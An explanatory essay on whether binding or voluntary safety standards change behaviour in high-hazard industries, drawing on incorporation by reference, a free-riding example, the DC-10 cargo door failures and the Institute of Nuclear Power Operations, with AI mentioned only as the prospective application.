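# Mandatory and voluntary safety standards in high-hazard industries: the evidence on compliance, and what it implies for AI

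## How safety standards become binding, and how compliance is measured

A safety standard is a written specification for equipment, procedures or management, meant to prevent accidents. Engineering societies, trade associations, governments and international agencies write them. Some are voluntary, meaning that no law or licence obliges a firm to follow them, though a customer or insurer may press it to. Others are binding by law, licence condition or regulator's order, with penalties for breach. Nuclear power, aviation, chemical manufacturing and offshore oil have used both for decades, sometimes for the same piece of equipment, and governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. Whether legal force changes what firms do, and how many people get hurt, is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as compliance.

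In high-hazard industries, a facility such as a chemical plant or drilling rig may run for decades without a serious accident and then have one that kills many people or pollutes a coastline. Much of the loss falls on outsiders who neither work for the firm nor buy from it. Roofing is also dangerous, but it is not called high-hazard because its accidents are frequent and each hurts only a few of its own workers. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a US expert committee on regulation and risk, gives several reasons why liability for damage may not make firms careful enough. The law sometimes caps liability, as it does for nuclear accidents and oil spills. Even without a cap, the damage may exceed everything the firm owns. Managers may also discount a disaster that will probably not happen while they hold the job.

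### From published guidance to licence condition

Several steps lie between a purely voluntary standard and a fully binding one. Published guidance is the least binding. When the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, issues a new edition of its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, publication alone does not oblige reactor owners to follow it. Engineers may follow it because they trust the people who wrote it.

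An industry body can make a standard a condition of membership. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical makers, requires its members to take part in Responsible Care, its health, safety and environmental programme. A company that dislikes the terms can leave the association and still make chemicals.

Insurers and customers can impose their own conditions. Marine insurers commonly require a ship to be "in class", meaning that a private body called a classification society has surveyed the ship and certified that it meets the society's rules. An owner who lets the certificate lapse may lose insurance cover even where no statute mentions those rules.

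Ignoring a voluntary standard can also cost an operator money after an accident. If a storage tank bursts and injures a neighbour, the neighbour may sue for negligence. In an American court, the neighbour's lawyer can usually offer the industry's tank code as evidence of what a reasonably careful operator would have done. An operator who ignored the code will then have to explain why, even though it was not obliged to follow it.

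An agency can make a privately written standard legally binding by citing it in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (Bremer, 2013) describes the US procedure, in which an agency names the document in its regulation, makes sure that the people affected can reasonably obtain it, and gets approval from the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The document then has the same legal force as if the agency had printed it in full. The practice began as a way to keep the Code of Federal Regulations short. It became more important from the 1970s, when federal policy began to favor private bodies' standards over those that agencies wrote themselves. Bremer reports a rough estimate by the Office of the Federal Register that the Code would be six or seven times as long if all the cited material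 were printed in it.

The *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database*, kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), currently lists 20,562 records of incorporation, covering 8,719 distinct standards. Neither figure is a count of safety standards, because the database lists the Postal Service's mailing manual many times and omits several categories, including the Federal Aviation Administration's airworthiness directives.

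The boiler code is an example of this mechanism. ASME's committees, which include plant owners and staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, the US regulator of civilian nuclear power), produce a new edition every two years. The Commission reviews it, proposes a rule, takes public comments and then writes the edition into its own regulations. The code's provisions then become "legally-binding NRC requirements", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026). The Commission can attach conditions to provisions. A condition may demand more safety than ASME did where the Commission has a technical concern, or excuse plants from some or all of a provision that research or experience has shown to be needlessly conservative. The Commission also approves "code cases", which are alternative methods published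 by ASME that plants may choose to use. The binding requirement can therefore differ from the voluntary standard in content. It can also be out of date, because the agency must cite a particular edition, and a later edition has no force until the agency amends its rule. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) did not propose to bring in a 2018 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers until December 2025.

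A standard cited in a regulation is not always binding. The Congressional Research Service notes that some incorporated standards serve only as references or guidance. A petition summarised in the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) similarly distinguished regulations that require a particular standard from those that mention it as one acceptable way to comply. Under the second kind, a firm may use another method if it can satisfy the regulator that the method is good enough.

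A licence condition is the most direct form of obligation, because it is part of an individual operator's permission to work. British offshore regulation comes close to this. Before an oil company can begin a planned activity in British waters, it must persuade the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, that its safety plan rests on rigorous analysis. It does this in a document called a safety case. The regulator's experts examine the plan, often ask for improvements, and later visit to check whether the company is following it.

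These steps are ordered by legal force, which may not match the commercial pressure they put on firms. For example, losing insurance can hurt a firm more than a small fine. International standards don't fit neatly into this order because bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency write them mainly for states, which then decide what to require of firms.

### Why binding does not mean prescriptive

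Whether a firm must follow a standard is a separate question from how much the standard leaves to the firm's judgement. People who argue about regulation often confuse the two, assuming that binding standards are prescriptive and voluntary ones are flexible. The National Academies' committee helps separate them by classifying regulations in two ways. A regulation may command a means (a particular action) or an end (an outcome to achieve or avoid). It may also work at the micro level, on one contributor to an accident, or at the macro level, on the overall problem that led the government to regulate.

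| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular type of valve. Usual label: "prescriptive" | Show that everyone can leave the building within a set time. Usual label: "performance-based" |
| Macro | Set up and run a safety management programme. Usual label: "management-based" | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. Usual label: "general duty" or "liability" |

The committee applied this scheme only to binding commands, but it fits voluntary standards equally well. A trade association can recommend a valve, a leak rate or a management programme, and a legislature can make any of them compulsory.

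Rules that require a safety management system cause the most confusion. Such a system is a firm's documented arrangements for finding hazards, controlling them, auditing the controls and correcting faults. Regulators often call these rules performance-based, because each firm designs its own system. The National Academies put them in the macro-means cell instead. The rules require a firm to manage risk in a certain way, and a firm that does so has complied even if its accident record does not improve. The firm may choose its valves and training courses, but it must have the system, however good its record.

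The argument for such rules is that catastrophes in complex plants tend to come from combinations of conditions specific to one site, which a regulator writing for a whole industry cannot foresee. On this view, the firm should look for these combinations itself because it knows its own plant better.

A binding rule can thus leave a firm considerable freedom in how it complies. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes a licensing route for new reactors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved in March 2026. Developers still need a licence, but they may use this route instead of the older, more prescriptive rules and propose their own measures of risk and methods of assessing it. Conversely, a rule that prescribes only a result may leave firms little or no choice in how to achieve it. The National Academies report that when the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit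 for one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90 per cent in 2007, most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else then available would meet the limit.

A standard's design also affects how easily anyone can check compliance. Inspectors from the US offshore regulator make more than 20,000 inspections a year, often at several facilities in a day, using a list of standard items. This works for equipment such as valves, but it is harder to check whether a company's managers really look for hazards, because reading the company's planning documents does not show an inspector whether the plan is carried out.

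### Adoption, implementation and outcome

A study that finds that "firms comply" may be referring to adoption, implementation or outcomes. Adoption is a firm's statement or decision that it follows a standard. Implementation means that the firm's daily operations meet the standard's requirements, as an inspection or audit would show. The outcome is the change in accidents, injuries or releases that the standard is meant to produce.

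Calder Chlorine is an invented firm that stores liquefied chlorine on the edge of a town. It signs up to a management standard that requires it to test its ten relief valves monthly and repair any fault within thirty days. The board passes a policy, hires a safety manager and buys record-keeping software. A researcher using a questionnaire would correctly record Calder as a full adopter.

In the yard, however, the technicians carry out only 70 of the 120 valve tests due that year. They sign for all 120, so an auditor who checked only the signatures would report perfect testing. They also log 40 faults but repair only 12 of them on time. Calder has fully adopted the standard but only partly follows it. Its safety outcome may also have worsened, since small leaks rose from three the year before to five, but numbers this small are weak evidence.

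According to the National Academies, some people in the offshore industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for producing a thick file on the management system that has little to do with how the work gets done. The National Academies committee also cites research suggesting that management-based rules can reduce risk at first, as managers deal with problems they had ignored, but that the effect is hard to sustain once the planning becomes paperwork. In one study of chemical risk plans, some smaller firms moved chemicals off-site to fall below the threshold at which the rules applied, and some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage.

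A firm may also follow a standard faithfully without becoming safer, because the standard addresses the wrong hazard or because the firm already did everything it requires. For example, many offshore drilling contractors work in several countries, and one based in Britain, where the law has long required management programmes, may change very little when the United States begins to require them too. Good outcomes can also be misleading. A careless firm can be lucky for years, and firms that join a voluntary programme may already have been safer than the rest (a selection effect).

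### Measuring accidents that hardly ever happen

Catastrophes are the most important outcome in a high-hazard industry and also the rarest, so it is hard to tell from them whether a safety standard works. Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has 200 plants, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe in any year. The industry should expect about one catastrophe every fifty years. If a new standard halves the risk at every plant, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises from about 82 per cent (e to the power −0.2) to about 90 per cent (e to the power −0.1). A decade without a catastrophe is likely either way, and only about 1.1 times as likely if the standard works, so it is weak evidence that the standard does. It would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to reject the old level of risk at the customary one-in-twenty threshold, and the original plants would no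 longer be running by then.

A disaster can happen even under a good rule, so a single disaster can be as misleading about whether a rule works as a decade without one. The National Academies accept that it may never be possible to prove empirically that a management-system rule is beneficial. Such rules rest on the presumption that steady attention to risk makes a catastrophe less likely.

Researchers therefore count more common things: minor injuries, small spills, near misses, violations that inspectors record, or the findings of third-party audits, which are checks by an organisation that is neither the firm nor the regulator. Most of the evidence on whether standards work is of this kind, and each substitute measure can be misleading in a different way.

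Minor accidents are plentiful, but they may have different causes from major ones. A campaign against slips and falls can lower a refinery's injury rate without making a corroded pipe any less likely to explode. The number of recorded violations depends on how often inspectors come and what they look for, so a rise may mean worse conduct or just more inspectors. Audit findings depend on whether the auditor checked the equipment or only the paperwork. Counts of near misses can make a firm that encourages its staff to report them seem more dangerous than one that punishes them for it. The US offshore regulator has had the Bureau of Transportation Statistics set up a confidential reporting system for near misses, hoping to learn which small events tend to precede disasters. But the National Academies warn that such events may be too weakly correlated with the risk of a major accident to be the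 basis for an enforceable limit.

Firms often collect the data by which others will judge them, and the committee notes that people in that position have been known to manipulate or fabricate it. Regulators and researchers may also choose a measure because it is easy to count and overlook how little it has to do with catastrophe, which the committee calls the "streetlight effect". Substitute measures still have some value. A fall in serious violations, for example, is some evidence of better implementation, which is what a standard can most directly change. But inferring fewer explosions from fewer minor injuries requires a separate argument.

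Explanations differ on what leads a firm to implement a standard it has adopted. Some point to legal obligation, arguing that a firm under competitive pressure will skimp on any precaution the law leaves optional. Defenders of self-regulation argue that an industry has the knowledge and the motive to police itself when one member's accident hurts all of them. Others emphasize inspection and credible penalties. They expect a firm to comply, whatever the standard's legal status, when it believes that someone will check and that a bad result will cost it money.

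## The case for binding requirements

Advocates of legally binding safety standards usually concede that firms follow many voluntary ones. But they argue that firms take only the precautions that pay for themselves, that the firms most in need of a precaution are often the ones that skip it, and that firms make less effort as time passes since the last disaster. Much of their reasoning concerns free-riding, which means benefiting from other firms' precautions without paying for one's own.

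### Why each firm abstains when all would gain

In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, each firm can take a precaution that costs $5 million a year and prevents expected losses of $12 million a year (the size of the possible losses multiplied by their probability). Of that $12 million, the firm would have lost $3 million in wrecked equipment and lost production. Its nine rivals would have lost another $3 million between them, or a third of a million each, because customers and politicians turn against a whole industry after an accident. The public would have lost the remaining $6 million.

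Each precaution is worth taking, since it costs 5 and saves 12. But a firm that acts alone pays 5 to save itself 3, and so loses 2. If all ten firms act, each saves 3 through its own precaution and another 3 through its rivals' (1/3 from each of the nine). Each firm then gains 6 for the 5 it paid, leaving it 1 better off than if none had acted.

Each firm still does better by abstaining, whatever the others do:

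| Rivals that take the precaution | Firm's net gain if it acts | Firm's net gain if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |

Taking the precaution leaves the firm 2 worse off in every row. Its rivals' choices change how much it receives from them, but its own precaution always costs it 5 and saves it only 3. So ten firms that all reason correctly end up with nothing, when each would have gained 1 if all had taken the precaution. Publishing a standard that recommends the precaution does not change these figures, but a law makes compliance worthwhile if the firm expects a breach to cost it more than the 2 it saves by not taking the precaution.

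Suppose the ten firms solve this problem by signing an agreement that they can enforce on one another. They will now take the precaution, because each firm's precaution costs 5 a year and saves the industry 6. If it cost 8 instead, the industry would have to spend 80 a year to save itself 60, so the firms would reject it. But the precaution would also have saved the public 60 a year, so society loses 40 a year when the firms reject it. The precaution is worth taking at any cost below 12 per firm, but an industry that counts only its own losses will reject it at any cost above 6.

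Liability could close this gap. If courts reliably made a firm pay for the public's losses, its stake would rise from 3 to 9, and it would take the precaution without any safety law, whether the cost was 5 or 8. The argument for binding rules therefore depends on the weaknesses of liability that the National Academies described, such as legal caps and firms that cannot pay for the damage they do.

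The same arithmetic suggests which firms will skip a voluntary standard. A firm with an expensive plant and a well-known name might have 6 of its own at stake instead of 3, and would meet the standard without being required to. A firm close to bankruptcy has less to lose, and a run-down plant costs more to make safe. So the owners of the plants most likely to have an accident may have the least reason to prevent one.

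Memory matters because managers act on the risk they perceive. Just after a disaster, they may think an accident is twice as likely as it really is, value their own saving at 6, and pay the 5 that the safety measure costs. After ten years without a disaster, they may think an accident is half as likely as it really is, value the saving at 1.5, and stop paying, even though the hazard hasn't changed. A binding rule stays in force during those years unless someone repeals it.

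These conclusions rest on invented numbers, and real firms can pressure a rival that abstains, so we need evidence to tell whether firms behave as the example predicts. A well-known piece of evidence is the cargo door of an airliner.

### The DC-10 cargo door

Aviation has both voluntary and binding ways to get an aircraft inspected or modified. A manufacturer can send airlines a service bulletin describing the work, which they may decline to do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can issue an airworthiness directive, which is legally binding and sets a deadline. The FAA often writes a directive by citing the manufacturer's bulletins, so voluntary instructions can become binding.

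The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a three-engine wide-body airliner, entered service in the early 1970s. To close its rear cargo door, a ramp worker ran an electric motor that drove four latches around rollers on the door sill. Once the latches had gone far enough, air pressure inside the aircraft could not force them back. The worker then pushed an outside handle into place, which slid a pin behind each latch, closed a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had stopped short, the pins were supposed to jam and keep the handle from closing. The vent door would then stay open, which would keep the aircraft from pressurizing.

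On June 12, 1972, a worker in Detroit could not close the handle on the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10, so he pushed it with his knee. The door's small vent door closed slightly crooked. He pointed this out to a mechanic, who let the flight go. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the cargo door blew off and the hold lost its pressure. The air still in the cabin pushed part of the floor down into the hold. The control cables for the tail and the rear engine ran through that floor, so the captain lost his rudder and much of his control over pitch. He landed at Detroit with all 67 people alive, 11 of them slightly hurt.

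The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its findings, explained the cargo door failure in *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973). The motor had received too little voltage to close the latches fully. Tests at the manufacturer showed that pushing the handle with about 120 pounds of force would close it with the locking pins out of place, and would bend the mechanism enough to turn off the warning light.

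McDonnell Douglas already knew that the motors were weak. It had issued bulletin 52-27 thirteen days before the accident, recommending thicker wiring and giving flight delays as the reason. American had not done the work, which was optional. But thirteen days is a short time, so this is weak evidence that airlines neglect bulletins. After the accident, the FAA told the NTSB that airlines would make this change within 300 flying hours. American's aircraft had averaged just under seven hours a day since delivery, so even that deadline would have allowed about six weeks.

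On July 6, 1972, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a locking system that made it physically impossible to close the handle and vent door unless the pins were in place. It also recommended requiring relief vents between the cabin and hold, so that losing a door would put less load on the floor. The FAA replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would carry out bulletins 52-27 and A52-35 within 300 hours. It was considering further changes, but doubted that complete venting was feasible.

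After Windsor the FAA had also drafted an emergency airworthiness directive on the door, according to the agency's later account. It never released the draft. McDonnell Douglas proposed to modify the fleet through its own bulletins, and the head of the FAA, John Shaffer, agreed. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* called this "a gentleman's agreement". An encyclopedia article, *DC-10 Case*, attributes the agreement to competition with Lockheed, which was selling a rival wide-body. The bulletins went only to DC-10 owners, whereas a directive is a public document. According to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*, Shaffer said in his defence that a service bulletin is as effective as a directive.

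One of these bulletins, McDonnell Douglas' *Service Bulletin 52-37* (1972), dealt with the forced handle. In it, first issued on July 3, the company acknowledged that cargo handlers were strong enough to close the vent door with the pins out. Its remedy was to readjust the pins and switches and fit a support plate to the rear door. The job took about 11 hours of labour, and the kit was free to airlines that ordered it within 90 days. Under "Compliance" the company wrote "Recommended." The FAA's letter of July 7 did not mention this bulletin.

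Airlines had also sent the manufacturer more than a hundred reports of trouble closing the door before the Windsor incident, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*. Two weeks after the incident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor for the doors, wrote a memo to his managers expressing grave doubts about the proposed fixes. According to *DC-10 Case*, Convair's contract meant that it might have to pay for expensive changes if it objected to the design so late, and it never raised the matter with McDonnell Douglas. Convair's incentive resembled the one in the ten-firm example, since it would have borne the cost of speaking up while most of the benefit went to passengers and airlines.

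On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London with a full load of passengers. The rear cargo door came off at about 11,000 feet. The floor was more heavily loaded than at Windsor and collapsed further, severing the cables that controlled the aircraft's pitch. Six passengers fell out with their seats. Seventy-seven seconds later the aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville, killing all 346 people on board.

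The FAA sent a directive by telegram four days after the crash. Its text, with later amendments, is in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975). Airlines had to complete the work in bulletins 52-27, A52-35 and 52-37, all from the early summer of 1972, before another flight. A trained person also had to check the doors before every departure.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27* (1974), a letter dated March 22, called this directive the first mandatory action the FAA had taken on the door, but said it still fell short of the Board's 1972 recommendation. Since October 1973, McDonnell Douglas had offered a redesigned "closed loop" lock, in bulletin 52-49, that would have met the recommendation. The FAA also ordered airlines to fit that lock by July 1. The following year it ordered stronger or better-vented floors in the DC-10 and in the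 wide-bodies made by Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus.

### What a directive would have changed

The French commission of inquiry thought the FAA had made a serious mistake by recommending the safety measures instead of mandating them through a directive. It urged regulators to use directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions". The US Congress similarly complained that the FAA had left too much to the manufacturer. The FAA left the measures optional for twenty months and then made them mandatory in four days, which suggests that a directive in 1972 might have saved 346 lives.

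The condition of the aircraft makes that less certain. According to the French findings, transcribed as *Conclusions TC-JAV*, nobody had fitted the support plate from bulletin 52-37 before delivery or noticed then that it was missing. Rough work on the lock tube showed that someone had begun the job. The pins and the warning-light switch were misadjusted, so a worker could close the handle without unusual force and the light would still go out. The man who closed the door in Paris noticed nothing wrong. No one used the inspection port to check whether the pins were in place, though its small size made this difficult.

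The records nevertheless showed the plate as installed. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that the construction logs listed all three door bulletins as done. McDonnell Douglas finished building the aircraft about three months after issuing the bulletins and delivered it about three months later.

McDonnell Douglas's bulletin 52-37 listed the aircraft that airlines should modify, and the one that crashed was not among them. The company committed to modifying unlisted aircraft before delivery or adding them in a later revision, so Turkish Airlines did not weigh up the recommendation and decline it. The FAA's account at one point describes the airline as having carried out only two of the three bulletins, but the French findings place the omission before the airline took delivery. Cost is also a poor explanation, because the job was so small. The omission looks more like a mistake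 on the production line that no one caught.

A further fault arose after delivery, when someone acted on another voluntary bulletin, McDonnell Douglas' *Service Bulletin 52-38* (1972), but altered the access to the latch drive in a way that did not match the instructions. Making the bulletin compulsory would not by itself have improved the workmanship.

The FAA doubts that a directive would have prevented the crash, because the records wrongly showed the work as complete. If it had made bulletin 52-37 compulsory in July 1972 but relied on paperwork to check compliance, an official would have found the log entry for the support plate and passed the aircraft. An inspector who opened the door and looked for the plate would have seen that it was missing, whether or not the bulletin was binding. This case is therefore stronger evidence for physical inspection than for binding requirements.

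Defenders of binding rules can answer that such rules and inspections tend to come together. The 1974 directive came with FAA inspections to confirm that airlines were complying in full, while the voluntary campaign of 1972 had no comparable check on this aircraft. The NTSB examined several DC-10s modified under the new directive, found that the pins were hard to see through the inspection port even with a flashlight, and asked for a better port. *DC-10 Case* cites critics who believe that people would have taken a directive more seriously. That may well be true of a mechanic about to sign for a part, but nobody can test it on this aircraft.

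A better argument is that a directive might have required a more thorough fix. By accepting bulletins, the FAA let the manufacturer choose the remedy as well as the timetable, and Time reports that the company's changes were less fundamental than those the NTSB wanted. The FAA says its unreleased draft mandated a redesign of the door's closing mechanism. If the FAA had insisted on a lock that no one could force shut, a missing support plate might not have mattered. But the redesigned lock did not appear until October 1973, and it is unclear whether a legal order would have produced it sooner. The FAA could also have issued a weak directive, as the NTSB thought it did at first in March 1974.

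The reach of a binding order also depends on jurisdiction. The March 1974 orders bound American operators, and the FAA sent them to foreign governments, according to *Order to modify DC10s in U.S* (1974), a Reuter dispatch in The Press. A directive in 1972 might have applied to this aircraft while it was still at the American factory. Once it was flying for a Turkish airline, enforcement would presumably have depended on Turkish authorities.

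### How often do airlines follow bulletins?

Even if a directive would have saved this flight, one disaster chosen after the event cannot show how often airlines follow bulletins. Suppose they carry out 98 of every 100 urgent bulletins. Accidents will be more common where the other two were not carried out, and investigators who trace an accident back will find the undone work. They have no reason to report on the 98 that were carried out. Investigators would also find undone work if airlines carried out only 50, so finding one unmodified aircraft provides little evidence of whether the system is good or bad.

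Two cargo door failures in 1989 show that a regulator may not use its power to impose binding requirements, and that attention can fade in a government agency as well as in a firm. A door opened on a United Airlines Boeing 747 near Honolulu, and nine passengers were lost. The NTSB partly blamed slow action by Boeing and the FAA after a similar incident in 1987. A month later a cargo DC-9 crashed in Texas after its door opened, and the Board criticised the FAA for not requiring a change to the door warning system. By the FAA's own account, it did not review the design of cargo doors on other airliners until after these two accidents, fifteen years after the Paris crash. Investigators selected these cases too because something went wrong, which limits how much they support the case for binding requirements.

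Comparing directives with bulletins requires knowing what share of aircraft had received each modification by a given date. The FAA writes that many carriers made the DC-10 changes voluntarily and retrained their ground staff, but gives no number. A simple comparison of completion rates would also be biased toward directives, because regulators reserve them for the most serious defects, while manufacturers issue bulletins for many kinds of problems, including wiring faults that delay flights. Airlines would probably complete more of the directives even if legal force had no effect on compliance. Maintenance records can also overstate completion, as they did for the Turkish aircraft, which was recorded as fully modified when it was not.

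Following one bulletin across the date it became compulsory would be more informative. The March 1974 directive exempted aircraft that had already had the work done, so the number of DC-10s that still needed it would show how much remained undone after twenty months in which the work was only recommended. That number would have to come from physical inspection. Other industries offer similar comparisons. In US offshore oil, for example, operators could adopt a voluntary management standard for years before the government required one.

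## The case for industry self-regulation

When one firm's accident costs its rivals money, the rivals have a reason to keep that firm careful. Defenders of self-regulation, in which an industry body sets rules for its own members, rely on this incentive. They also argue that fellow operators understand a plant better than a government inspector does, and that they can hold one another to higher standards than a law could impose.

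The people who run a reactor usually see its problems first. Operators were the first to identify all 16 significant nuclear plant events that the NRC reported for 1993, according to a government audit quoted in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996). The Project on Government Oversight, the watchdog group that published the report, treats this as a sign of weak regulation. Operators also learn things that would help other plants, if someone passes them on. About 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure. The shift supervisor worked out what was wrong and saved the reactor, but according to the nuclear commentator Jack Devanney, nobody told the rest of the industry.

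Supporters of self-regulation argue that it can demand more than the law does, because nearly every licensed plant must be able to meet a legal limit, whereas peers can press an average plant to match the best. The NRC allows a nuclear worker to receive 5 rem of radiation a year. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study of worker safety for a federal commission, found that no worker at a US nuclear power plant had received more than 3 rem in a year for many years. In 2008, only five received more than 2 rem.

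The ten-firm example shows why rivals might apply such pressure. A firm that skipped the $5 million precaution saved $2 million and cost its nine rivals $3 million between them. The rivals would gain by spending anything up to $3 million to make it comply, and a penalty of more than $2 million would be enough. But each rival would gain only a third of a million dollars, so each would rather free-ride on the other eight unless all the firms pay for a body to do the policing.

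### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities set up a self-regulatory body after March 28, 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The industry says the accident injured no one, but utilities went on to cancel nearly 100 planned or half-built reactors. A presidential commission reported in October that meeting government requirements does not guarantee safety, and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". By then the utilities had incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they formally launched in December. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since.

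INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, described the procedure in 2011. INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest worked at other companies' plants and joined for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site, and up to two more weeks writing its report and reviewing it with INPO's president. It watched operators work through exercises on a simulator and, where possible, start up or shut down the real plant. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists. The utility had to reply with a plan to address each problem,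 and INPO passed useful lessons to other plants with the site's name removed.

INPO also graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives, 26 of them by then, in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent got a 2, and the rest got a 3 or 4. At the larger conference dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the sites that got a 1.

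Utilities' training programmes go through a similar review, and INPO renews their accreditation every two years. Accreditation has some legal effect, because the NRC has formally accepted selected INPO programmes as a way for plants to meet its requirements.

A utility would find it hard to leave INPO. Plants insure their own equipment and clean-up costs through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own. It charges lower premiums to sites with good INPO grades, which the insurer's staff may read at INPO's office but not copy. It also requires utilities to belong to INPO or show that they have arranged equivalent oversight. No utility has tried the second option, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any that did. INPO membership is therefore voluntary in much the same way as a shipowner's membership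 of a classification society.

The Price-Anderson Act, which governs claims by outsiders after a nuclear accident, gives utilities another reason to watch one another. Each operator buys a first layer of liability insurance. If claims exceed that layer, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to a fixed limit per reactor. If an accident caused $4 billion of claims above the first layer and the country had 100 reactors, owners would owe $40 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would therefore owe $400 million, even if the accident happened at another company's plant.

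Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and says that the utilities understood it only after Three Mile Island, which led them to create INPO. The Act does not make a careless owner more careful, however, because sharing the bill equally per reactor reduces what that owner pays for its own carelessness. It gives the other owners a reason to make that owner more careful, but they need some way to do so. The Act also caps nuclear liability, so losses above the cap give no owner a reason to act.

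### Hostages of each other

Soon after the accident, Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other nuclear chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which takes its title from that remark, Joseph Rees argued that INPO succeeded through "communitarian regulation", by turning separate companies into a community with its own morality.

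In his account, each utility had operated in isolation before 1979. Many managers had come from coal and oil plants and ran reactors the same way, with little sense of how much closer supervision a reactor needed. The accident showed the utilities that the public would judge them together. INPO then set out what a responsible person in each job should do, from the control room to the boardroom, and inspected whether head office was supporting its plant. When it found in the mid-1980s that American plants were lagging behind those in France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, it raised its standards. INPO's board consisted of industry executives, but they rarely overruled its staff.

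Rees particularly emphasized embarrassment. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, reproduce his interview with a chief executive who had attended the annual showing of grades. The chief executive said that those with 1s would "puff up" and smile, while those with the worst grades grew uneasy as the discussion turned to their problems. He attributed the effect to ego and called it "management by embarrassment".

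Other executives describe the same pressure. In 2010 Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two Cook reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Morris ran both, so INPO may well have directed his attention to the reactors. But a reactor accident could also have ruined his company, so he had reason to watch the reactors closely even without INPO. Executives who pay for a self-regulator also have an interest in saying that it works, particularly when the alternative is more government regulation. Rees found that INPO's founders had hoped to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC.

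### What happened when a utility resisted

INPO at first had trouble getting members to act on its findings. James Ellis, its president, testified in 2010 that some members were still not responding after INPO's first five years and several rounds of evaluations. A panel of senior industry figures under Lee Sillin, a former utility chairman, reviewed INPO in 1985 and recommended blunter reports and numerical grades.

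The hardest case was Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. The inspectors blamed company practices and a lack of support from head office. A second evaluation a year later also found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him privately, but the next evaluation still found many faults.

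The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, which a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. In 1988, more than three years after the first bad report, the company's top managers lost their jobs. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant improved.

Taylor and Wolak describe a stalemate that the industry panel broke, and they leave out the shutdown order. The oil spill commission includes the order and says that INPO's concerns prompted it. The order matters because the company had resisted years of private pressure until then, and INPO had no legal power to stop the plant from earning money. But the NRC might have found it difficult to remove a utility's senior management, and the panel's verdict helped to do that. Ellis said that INPO had also persuaded several other operators to shut down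 or delay restarting until they fixed particular faults, but he did not say how often the NRC was pressing them too.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

Ellis gave the oil spill commission these figures for a typical American plant, which Stoneturn Consultants reprint:

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 63 per cent | above 91 per cent |
| Automatic shutdowns a year | 7 | 0 |
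| Workers' collective radiation exposure | (baseline) | about one-sixth of the baseline |

The capacity factor, which is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce by running at full power all year, has since levelled off. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) reports that a closely related measure stayed at about 91 or 92 per cent from 2007 to 2014. Stoneturn report that the average dose among workers who received any radiation fell by more than 90 per cent after Three Mile Island.

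These measures differ in what they show about safety. Radiation dose is a direct measure of harm to workers, though not of the risk of a meltdown. An automatic shutdown means something disturbed the plant enough to trip its protective systems, so a fall from seven a year to none probably means better operation. The capacity factor is mainly a commercial measure. It is higher when a plant rarely breaks down, and such a plant is likely to be in good order, but an owner can also raise the figure for a while by putting off repairs.

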